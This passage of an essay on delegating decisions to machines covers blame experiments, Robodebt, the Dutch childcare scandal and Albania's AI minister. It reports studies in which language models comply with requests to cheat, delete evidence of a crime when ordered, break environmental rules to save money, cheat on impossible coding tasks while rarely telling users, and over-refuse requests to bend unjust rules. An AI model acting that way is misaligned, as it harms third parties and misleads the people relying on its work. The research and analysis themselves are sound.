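| Good outcome, machine delegate | 23.78 | 27.00 |

Even after a bad outcome, people gave rewards on average, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. The only statistically significant difference between the columns is in the second row. People who delegated to a machine that failed received 4.43 units more than people who failed on their own. Feier and colleagues conclude that deciders can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

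The evidence for this is limited. The researchers tested each row separately and did not report a test of whether the gap of 4.43 for machines was reliably larger than the gap of 0.97 for people. Participants also gave machine delegators somewhat more after a good outcome, though that difference could be due to chance. They may simply have approved of using the algorithm, regardless of the outcome.

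Delegators did not seem to expect any leniency. When the delegate was a machine, 56 per cent of people delegated, compared with 46 per cent when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who delegated mainly thought they had made many mistakes.

Delegating to a person gave almost no protection from blame in this experiment, unlike in the Zurich experiment. One likely reason is that the delegator gained nothing from a bad outcome. People have less reason to look for a culprit when someone gets a puzzle wrong by mistake than when someone selfishly chooses an unfair split.

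Other experiments gave different results for machines. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who behaved selfishly on the advice of an AI received about as much punishment as those who followed a human adviser. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites work by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. It is therefore unclear whether a machine protects a decider from other people's anger better than a human delegate does.

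### Feeling less responsible

Deciders may also punish themselves through guilt. Hüholt and Szech's own experiments are useful here because nobody else could punish the decider. The 5,639 participants chose between two real donations to charities that reduce child deaths. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers paid out one donation for every ten participants.

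Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the rest could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated never learned the result. In the first experiment, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and just under 7 per cent to the person. The second experiment used samples that matched the German and American populations on traits such as age and gender, and some of its participants made only a hypothetical choice.

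| Type of choice | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People were more willing to delegate to AI, and less willing to delegate to a person, when the decision had real consequences. In surveys, people usually say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. These experiments suggest that some people change their minds when they have to make such a decision themselves.

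Hüholt and Szech think that AI gives people a respectable excuse. Of those who delegated to it in the first experiment, 44 per cent said it would decide better, while only 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. The researchers had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it learned to imitate the same kind of people who served as human delegates.

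In the second experiment, participants who could delegate to AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People seem to think slightly better of AI when that would help them avoid a difficult choice. Participants who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate, and in every version of the experiment, most participants made the decision themselves.

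The donations did not affect participants' own pay. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a recipient, so they were tempted to keep more for themselves. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did so anyway, and they gave significantly less money. Because participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, those who did may already have differed from the others. They were not simply more selfish, though, because people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that such people have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money.

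### Cheating without saying so

How people instruct a machine also affects their honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned 1 cent for a reported one, 2 cents for a two and so on up to 6 cents. Some reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them.

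| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for training the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures were almost the same in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

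Participants who cheat by writing rules have to write down a lie, such as an instruction to report a six after rolling a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit and let the machine produce the false numbers. Köbis and colleagues argue that this lets people cheat without having to think of themselves as cheats. Nobody could punish the participants, so less guilt is a more likely explanation than less fear. But when the researchers asked directly about moral emotions, the answers showed no clear pattern.

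It is debatable whether turning a dial towards profit is dishonest, since the researchers offered the option. The result held when they relabelled the dial, but some participants may still have thought that every setting was allowed. That ambiguity also makes the finding relevant to institutions, because a minister who would never order officials to refuse valid claims might approve software whose stated goal is to reduce spending on benefits.

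### A delegate that does not refuse

In later experiments by the same researchers, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a large language model. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty. In the die-roll task, participants did not request significantly more cheating from the model than from the person.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that human delegates carried out 42 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. Many of the people who refused gave up a bonus they could have earned by complying.

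The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money and then declared their income, knowing that the 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. Human delegates carried out 26 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent. This time participants did want slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human delegates.

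A delegate that rarely refuses can increase cheating even if deciders feel as guilty as ever. Suppose 100 people delegate the die-roll task and 20 of them ask for full cheating. At the rates in the experiment, human delegates would carry out about 8 of those requests and GPT-4 about 19. All 11 extra cases are requests that human delegates would have refused.

Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating and the other models with 98 per cent. Reminding the models about fairness and honesty helped somewhat, but an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions, worked best. Such bans would be hard to apply widely, because someone would have to foresee and ban every kind of cheating.

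### What newer models do

Those models are now old. Later research, which uses different tasks, finds that newer models vary enormously.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models as monitors of messages at a fictional company. The chief executive had apparently attacked a whistleblower, and he ordered the model to delete the victim's messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 and two Claude models never complied in ten attempts each. The other 12 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, deleted evidence at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four that never complied, had readily lied about die rolls, so a model that refuses to hide a violent crime may still help with petty dishonesty.

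Business pressure can also lead models to break rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time, and they did so less often when a manager asked them to save money.

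Mentioning a penalty could reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told only the requirement, but did so only 34 per cent of the time when also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A fine for non-compliance would fall on the company and cost the model nothing, but the models weighed it against the savings in their written reasoning.

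Some newer models also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of 240 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. The other two models in the main comparison, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, cheated about two-thirds of the time. When models cheated, they clearly explained the problem to the user only 27 per cent of the time. A decider who delegates to such a model may get dishonest work without wanting it or knowing about it.

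Machines can also be more scrupulous than people. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven models and 1,201 people to advise investors. The models never endorsed a fraudulent investment in their first reply, while 13 to 14 per cent of the human advisers did. However, the person asking for help in this study was the likely victim of the fraud, whereas in the die-roll and tax tasks that person stood to gain from cheating. A model that protects its user well could easily fail to protect other people.

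Refusing is also not always the right response. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models refused 75.4 per cent of requests for help getting around rules that did not deserve obedience, such as unjust or absurd ones. A conscientious official may refuse to cheat for her minister and also bend a senseless rule for a claimant. Training a model to refuse more often might lead it to refuse to cheat, as she does, but make it less likely to bend a senseless rule.

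### From small stakes to institutions

The sums in these experiments were tiny. People might lie less if they were risking their careers, or more if they could win a large contract. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. This gives some reason to think the results apply to individuals outside the experiments, but it doesn't show that they apply to a government department choosing software.

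Receivers in the Zurich game also knew who had made the choice and could punish that person cheaply. Someone whose benefit claim is wrongly refused usually has neither advantage. She may not know whether the minister, the software company or a local manager caused the error, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Her uncertainty could protect deciders more than delegation did in the laboratory, or she might blame the minister for everything because his is the only name she knows.

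Blame can also fall on someone with little power. Feier and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if they could not have prevented the failure. If an official has to approve hundreds of software decisions a day, the public may blame her for the software's errors. Her superiors would then escape punishment, much as the Zurich dictators did.

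Institutions differ from the games in ways that could help keep deciders responsible. A dictator delegated once, with no chance to inspect or correct the result, whereas an agency can test its software and record what the software does. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An agency that keeps using a system after learning that it usually harms people can't claim to be surprised by the harm. Under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, if β rose to 0.95 while α and δ stayed the same, the dictator's share of responsibility would rise from 2 per cent to about 84 per cent. But the experiment with the powerless intermediary suggests that the public may blame the decider less than the formula predicts.

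Punishment also differs from a loss of perceived legitimacy. None of these experiments measured whether participants thought the dictator had the right to divide the money, or whether they would accept his decisions in future. Everyone knew that a random draw had given him the role. A citizen could forgive a minister for a machine's mistake and still object to the minister letting it decide.

Courts and regulators don't have to follow the public's instincts about blame. Köbis and colleagues mention RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, accusing it of an unlawful pricing scheme that harmed millions of renters. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool had turned users' vague prompts into detailed but false customer reviews. In both cases the authorities pursued the company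 behind the software.

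## What happens to accountability and trust when agencies decide by software

The US Justice Department knew which company to pursue when it sued RealPage, and it had lawyers who could demand documents. A woman who loses a disability benefit because of faulty software may have only a letter from the agency. In principle the agency can explain the decision, correct it and discipline whoever was at fault, but whether it does depends on what people at each stage know and have the power to change.

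### One decision, from rule to appeal

Suppose the law grants the benefit to anyone too ill to work more than 15 hours a week. No database records that, so policy staff choose facts the agency can count, such as medical appointments and prescriptions. A contractor trains a model on past claims. The model scores this woman's claim at 0.31, and the agency refuses claims that score below 0.4. An official sees the score and a draft refusal letter, and approves the letter. The woman appeals, and a tribunal restores her benefit.

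| Stage | What people should contribute | How it can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Lawyers judge whether the chosen facts match the law | The agency picks facts that are easy to count, and nobody asks the lawyers |
| Model | Developers explain which facts lower a score | The model is too complex to explain, or the contract keeps it secret |
| Official | She judges whether the score makes sense for this person | She sees only the score and has two minutes for each file |
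| Citizen | The claimant corrects mistakes about herself | Her letter doesn't say which facts counted against her |
| Appeal | The tribunal corrects the decision, and the agency changes its conduct | The agency pays this claimant and keeps using the same rule |

Accountability in Bovens's sense can break down at any of these stages. An early failure can also undermine later stages, because a tribunal can't test reasons that nobody recorded. In the last row, the woman's win didn't help people who got the same letter and didn't appeal. That failure is the hardest to notice because her appeal seems to have worked.

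### When nobody can fairly take the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, and called this a responsibility gap. We normally blame people only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator answers for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules. Its programmers can't predict what it will do, and its operator may not understand it well enough to step in. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

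Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI does not have to make public agencies less accountable. They say people create "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, through their decisions about the technology and the institution. Others can blame an agency for choosing to install a system it can't predict. Similarly, someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is to blame for a bite even if he couldn't have known which child it would bite.

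This reply works well against careless agencies, but less well if an agency tested its software thoroughly and the software still did harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful surgeon's patient dies, though the agency can still owe the victim compensation. Most government failures are probably more ordinary and involve people who could have known better but are hard for outsiders to identify.

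Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human protects the system's reputation. She developed the idea partly from the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft into the Atlantic. The pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them hid how unprepared the automation had left them.

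### Signing without deciding

Many agencies promise that a human will review what their software recommends. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Engin, Gordon and colleagues argue that this review is often nominal, because the reviewer lacks the capacity or the authority to disagree. They also think the problem gets worse as software improves, since a person has less reason to question a system that is usually right.

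Suppose an official approves 200 software decisions a day, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and a proper check takes half an hour. She can check about 15 files in a working day and will find an error roughly once every three days. Meanwhile, nearly four wrong decisions will go out under her name every day. After a few months she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares agencies that decide by software to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to handle documents. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, and so to influence which problems an emperor thought were urgent. Niu argues that software that searches the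 files, ranks them and drafts the decision can gain similar influence, even though a human still signs it.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This fits the theory that efficient offices absorb their mistakes before outsiders see them. But well-run governments may also make fewer mistakes, and it's impossible to tell which explanation is right from a count of public incidents. There is stronger evidence from Australia that an agency can hide its failures.

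### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who seemed to have under-reported. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, described how it worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

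For years, the Department of Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 differences from three tax years, with as little staff involvement as possible. A letter told people to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

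Suppose a student works full time for half the year and earns A$26,000, then studies for the other half, earns nothing and claims a benefit. She reports her income correctly every fortnight. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$400, the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her debt to A$4,290.

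Students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and the academic year doesn't. An expert who wrote a report for the commission made this point in Austaxpolicy, and found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s. The law based payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

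The scheme put the burden of proof on people who often had no evidence. It went back about five years, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and the designers left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that it would often rely on averages. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The notices didn't explain how it had calculated the debts.

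### Who knew about the problem

Many people told the government that averaging was wrong.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, said averaging might not be consistent with the law | Work on the proposal continued |
| February 2015 | A briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would need to change | He approved further work, but the paper that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
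| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the human services minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
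| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General reached a similar conclusion | In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone |

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that Holmes found no evidence that the 2014 legal advice had reached the department running the scheme. This only partly excuses that department, because its own February briefing mentioned the other department's view that the law would have to change.

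The tribunal's rulings are a real example of the failure in the last row of the earlier table. The department obeyed each ruling for the person who had appealed, but it didn't challenge the reasoning in a higher tribunal or apply it to anyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, should have been another check. When he began investigating in early 2017, social services officials gave him new legal advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. He pressed for earlier advice, and they sent the 2014 document with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the royal commission found that pressure on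 the lawyer influenced the new advice. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised the online system but concluded that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned the scheme, which made Robodebt harder to challenge than if nobody had investigated.

### Who paid for Robodebt

The Australian government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts. The Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000. Some people paid debts they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise, and others spent weeks looking for old payslips. Newspapers reported the suicide of a young man. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation. The refunds and compensation came from taxpayers,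 not from the people who had designed or approved the scheme.

Holding individuals to account took much longer than creating the debts. In July 2023 Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An outside judge then reconsidered the referrals. The investigation that followed included 35 days of private witness hearings.

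In March 2026, eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister, and the former head of the Department of Human Services. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

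The investigators had to decide whether particular acts met a legal definition of corruption, not who was responsible for a bad policy, so the four people they cleared had not necessarily governed well. Other bodies also investigated people whom Holmes had referred, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all those investigations are now complete. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads. Without that change, an official who left before the scandal broke could avoid even an inquiry.

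Much of the responsibility for Robodebt therefore went unpunished, but there is little sign of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The calculation was mostly division, and people could predict its errors without running it. The scheme was far simpler than current AI, and officials drove it by choosing to rely on averages, to leave out the telephone number and to keep the problem from Cabinet and the Ombudsman. Automation mattered mainly because it let the department act on so many cases. Compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 files at 20,000 a year, and many would surely have noticed that the student in the example had reported correctly.

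The people behind Robodebt also had a stake in the scheme, but it gave them a reason to continue. The government had announced that the package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years, so anyone who admitted that averaging was unlawful would have had to explain a budget shortfall. The penalty for continuing was distant and uncertain. This fits the argument that deciders respond to the consequences they expect to face. It is only one case, though, and nobody knows whether a more reliable penalty would have led the officials to stop the scheme or to hide its flaws more carefully.

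### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, senior politicians did face visible consequences. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It could demand back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their homes and marriages broke up because of the debts.

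From 2013 the authority used software to help choose whom to investigate. The model learned from past cases and gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they had no explanation to test.

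The model was closer to modern AI than Robodebt's division was, but much simpler than today's systems. People, not the model, created the policy of reclaiming everything over a small mistake. Parliament had passed a strict law, officials had read it harshly, and the highest administrative court had accepted their reading until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry criticised all three in December 2020. The case fits Bovens's problem of many hands better than Matthias's responsibility gap.

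Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021. An election was already due in March, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers until a new government took office. Rutte's party won the election with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before, and the four coalition parties together gained two seats. Rutte remained prime minister. The leader of the opposition Labour Party, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership because of the scandal, so one of the clearest personal losses fell on a politician outside the government. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which moved public money within the state.

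The election doesn't show that the resignation was a sacrifice that restored trust. It took place during the pandemic, when voters had many other reasons to favour or reject the government, and most had never received a demand from the childcare benefits office. A party can win an election while the people its government wronged still deny that they owe the tax authority any obedience. Australia's governing coalition likewise won an election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. Elections are a poor guide to whether either scheme damaged perceived legitimacy.

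### Trust rises while the sense of control falls

Survey experiments can isolate reactions to software much better. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) registered their predictions and then tested British opinion with 1,198 people from an online panel that roughly matched the population by sex, age and politics. Each participant read three short descriptions, about checking taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail.

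Some descriptions said that people did the work, as they do now. Others said that AI handled routine tasks and described the benefits. The rest described the same benefits but also warned either that the government would lose its own skills and become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively, or that nobody could properly see how the AI reached them. After each description, participants rated how much they trusted the government and how far they felt that both they and their country were losing control over important decisions.

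| Version | Trust in government (1 to 7) | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| AI, with a warning about dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, with a warning about challenging decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, with a warning about opacity | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Hearing about efficient AI raised trust by half a point, about a third of a standard deviation, and increased the sense of lost control by a quarter of a standard deviation. The warnings increased that sense by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation. The share of people who answered above the middle of the scale rose from 45 per cent when humans did the work to 82 per cent after the warning about dependence. About two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI. The results were similar for taxes, welfare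 and bail.

The wording of the questions partly explains the rise in trust. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make its work more efficient. Someone could agree for that reason and still doubt that the government meant well. The two questions about control were also broad. One mentioned "anonymous forces beyond my control", a phrase that fits software better than it fits a named official.

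The effects of the warnings suggest that people will judge an agency's software by whether they can understand, contest and reverse its decisions, and that speed alone won't satisfy them. The effects don't show that people object to machines as such, because no version described a human office whose decisions were just as hard to challenge, or an AI system with a quick and effective appeal. Participants might have been as unhappy with such a human office as they were with the software.

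Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works and lose public trust later as people learn about its risks. Their experiment supports the idea that learning about these risks would reduce trust, but it measured reactions within a few minutes. Over time, people might get used to automated welfare decisions, as they got used to cash machines, or they might become angrier after a scandal like Robodebt. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone felt less obliged to pay taxes or obey the law, so its results on trust are only indirect evidence about perceived legitimacy.

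The descriptions never varied the consequences an official would face for a mistake, so the fall in perceived control could come from having no one to blame, having no one to talk to, or a general dislike of AI.

Research on blame gives deciders less reason to expect protection than laboratory delegation games do. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024) reports two preregistered US survey experiments about judges who received an algorithm's advice. The researchers did not find that judges drew less blame for a bad outcome when they followed the algorithm, or more when they overruled it. Blame also did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources. People who thought a judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed the judge more.

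A judge is unusually easy to blame because everyone knows who made the ruling. The Robodebt notices came from a department, and the people who received them could not tell which official had chosen income averaging.

### Whether some decisions need a human

Engin and colleagues would keep a human involved in certain decisions however good software becomes. They argue that public authority is legitimate only if somebody can be punished, removed or overruled for misusing it, and if a chain of authorisation connects that person to the public. An agency can record and audit everything its software does, but it can't punish the software. Having a second AI system check the first doesn't help, because the chain still doesn't end with a person.

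From this they conclude that a human must take part in making any decision that involves fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible effects or a moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. They call these decisions the non-delegable core, and their examples include bail, welfare and child protection. They don't claim that humans would decide more accurately, so improving the model would not address their argument.

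Schmitz and Bryson also think that humans must answer for decisions, but they are more optimistic about fitting AI into an agency. Bureaucracies have always limited what an individual official may decide. In exchange for following the rules, officials get a secure job and take little personal blame, while responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. A standard form or a procedure manual shapes thousands of decisions without being responsible for any of them, and Schmitz and Bryson think the same can be true of AI. They would require clear and fair lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system works. They would also require that AI not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law legitimately or protect the public's long-term interests.

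With those safeguards, they argue, AI could make an agency more legitimate, for example by keeping better records of who decided what. But their account still relies on officials obeying the rules partly because they care about their time, freedom and careers, which software does not. Schmitz and Bryson also warn about losing the useful variety of consciences in an office full of people. One official may bend a rule, another may report a colleague, and a third may question an instruction. Replacing them all with one system could remove the person who would have objected.

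Administrative law offers a further reason for optimism, because legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American law for using AI to govern AI. Legislatures must give an agency a guiding principle, and courts can require the agency to state its true reasons rather than invent a justification later. The public can comment on new rules before they take effect. Caputo thinks researchers may eventually learn more about why an AI system made a decision than anyone can learn about why a human agency did. That would also help a benefit claimant, provided the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision.

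Engin and colleagues accept that well-designed software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but they argue that this improves the decision without making anyone responsible for it. However, a minister who approves the software can bear that responsibility and can lose office. So the two sides disagree about whether it is enough for a human to answer for the system, or whether a human must also consider each person it affects.

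Both sides could cite Robodebt. The department removed compliance officers from most cases, and those officers might have spotted absurd debts, which supports Engin and colleagues' view. But the scheme also had a responsible minister, a tribunal, an ombudsman and lawyers who saw the problem early. They failed to stop it because other people withheld information or ignored what they said. Adding an official with two minutes per debt and a target to meet would probably have changed little.

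Requiring real human judgment would also slow an agency down. The delay seems worth accepting when a scheme takes money back from people years later, because waiting does them little harm and a wrong demand can do a great deal. The case is weaker for approving new claims, where a person with no income may prefer a correct payment from a machine this week to a considered one from an official in two months. The argument for reserving a core of decisions for humans is therefore strongest when the state imposes a burden. Even then, the official needs enough time, information and authority to say no.

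### Albania's minister without a stake

Albania's government advertised a machine's inability to bear a penalty as a strength, though most of this debate treats it as a weakness. Diella, the AI system that became the country's procurement minister in September 2025, had previously helped people use the government's website. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that Diella would make the awarding of public contracts completely free of corruption.

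Deciding by software understandably appeals to people in a country where many expect officials to favour their friends, because software can't take a bribe. But a corrupt official can still rig the outcome. If he writes a contract so narrowly that only his cousin's company can meet its terms, a system that scores the bids correctly will award the contract to that company.

The decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so Diella also didn't become the decider in any ordinary legal sense. Opposition politicians objected that the constitution requires ministers to be people. *Experimenting with algorithmic governance*, an academic reflection on the case, treats it as a turning point in the relationship between technology and democratic institutions. That may give the title of minister too much weight, since there is little public evidence of how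 many contracts Diella has influenced, or whether companies and citizens now trust the results more.

In December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella, the government's AI minister, placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders. The alleged offences involved the kind of human influence over contracts that the government had said an AI minister would end, and did not depend on anything Diella had decided.

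## When governments no longer need soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate

Citizens can penalize the people who govern them for bad decisions by refusing to cooperate. A finance minister who sacrificed nothing for her job and whom no court can fine still has a reason to treat taxpayers fairly if she needs millions of them to file honest returns. Kant expected citizens to hesitate before approving a war they would have to fight. Even if nobody asks for their approval, they can refuse to enlist.

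### Consent that depends on how a government behaves

The American political scientist Margaret Levi has spent decades studying why people pay taxes and join armies. According to Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu's (2022) review of her 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*, rulers try to raise more revenue for their own purposes but face limits, including the expense of forcing everybody to pay. Rulers therefore benefit from what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which most people choose to pay, knowing that the government may punish them if they don't.

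According to Levi's idea of contingent consent, people will make that choice if they think the government is trustworthy and other people are doing their share. If they lose either belief, some will stop complying even though the law hasn't changed. In *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022), she argues that a government earns this trust by delivering services, following fair procedures and catching people who cheat. Willing compliance then gives it the means to deliver more.

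Suppose a million people each owe £1,000 in tax, and the government spends £500 collecting from each person who won't pay willingly. If 95 per cent pay willingly, collecting from the rest costs £25 million. If only half do, it costs £250 million. The higher level of trust saves the government £225 million, or 22.5 per cent of its £1 billion revenue, so even a finance minister who cared only about money would spend something to keep it.

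Levi prefers to study what people do, because answers to general survey questions about trust may only show what people think of the current politicians. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French speakers hardly at all. Many French speakers thought the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. They also believed the federal government had broken its promises about bilingual education, and they feared getting orders in a language they didn't understand. They may have felt less loyalty to Britain too, so we can't attribute the whole difference in volunteering to their view of Canada's government. Levi accepts that people sometimes refuse out of laziness or greed, and she looks for their motives in sources such as sermons, novels and proclamations.

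Surveys also support the theory. In *Legitimating beliefs*, Levi and Audrey Sacks found that people in a range of African countries felt more obliged to comply with the tax authorities where government was more effective and seemed fairer to them. That sense of obligation is close to perceived legitimacy. Levi, Sacks and Tyler argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (2009) that a legitimate government can expect more cooperation with taxes and enlistment. Rulers who need this cooperation therefore have a reason to be trustworthy, though some may find it easier just to appear trustworthy.

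### Conscripting wealth

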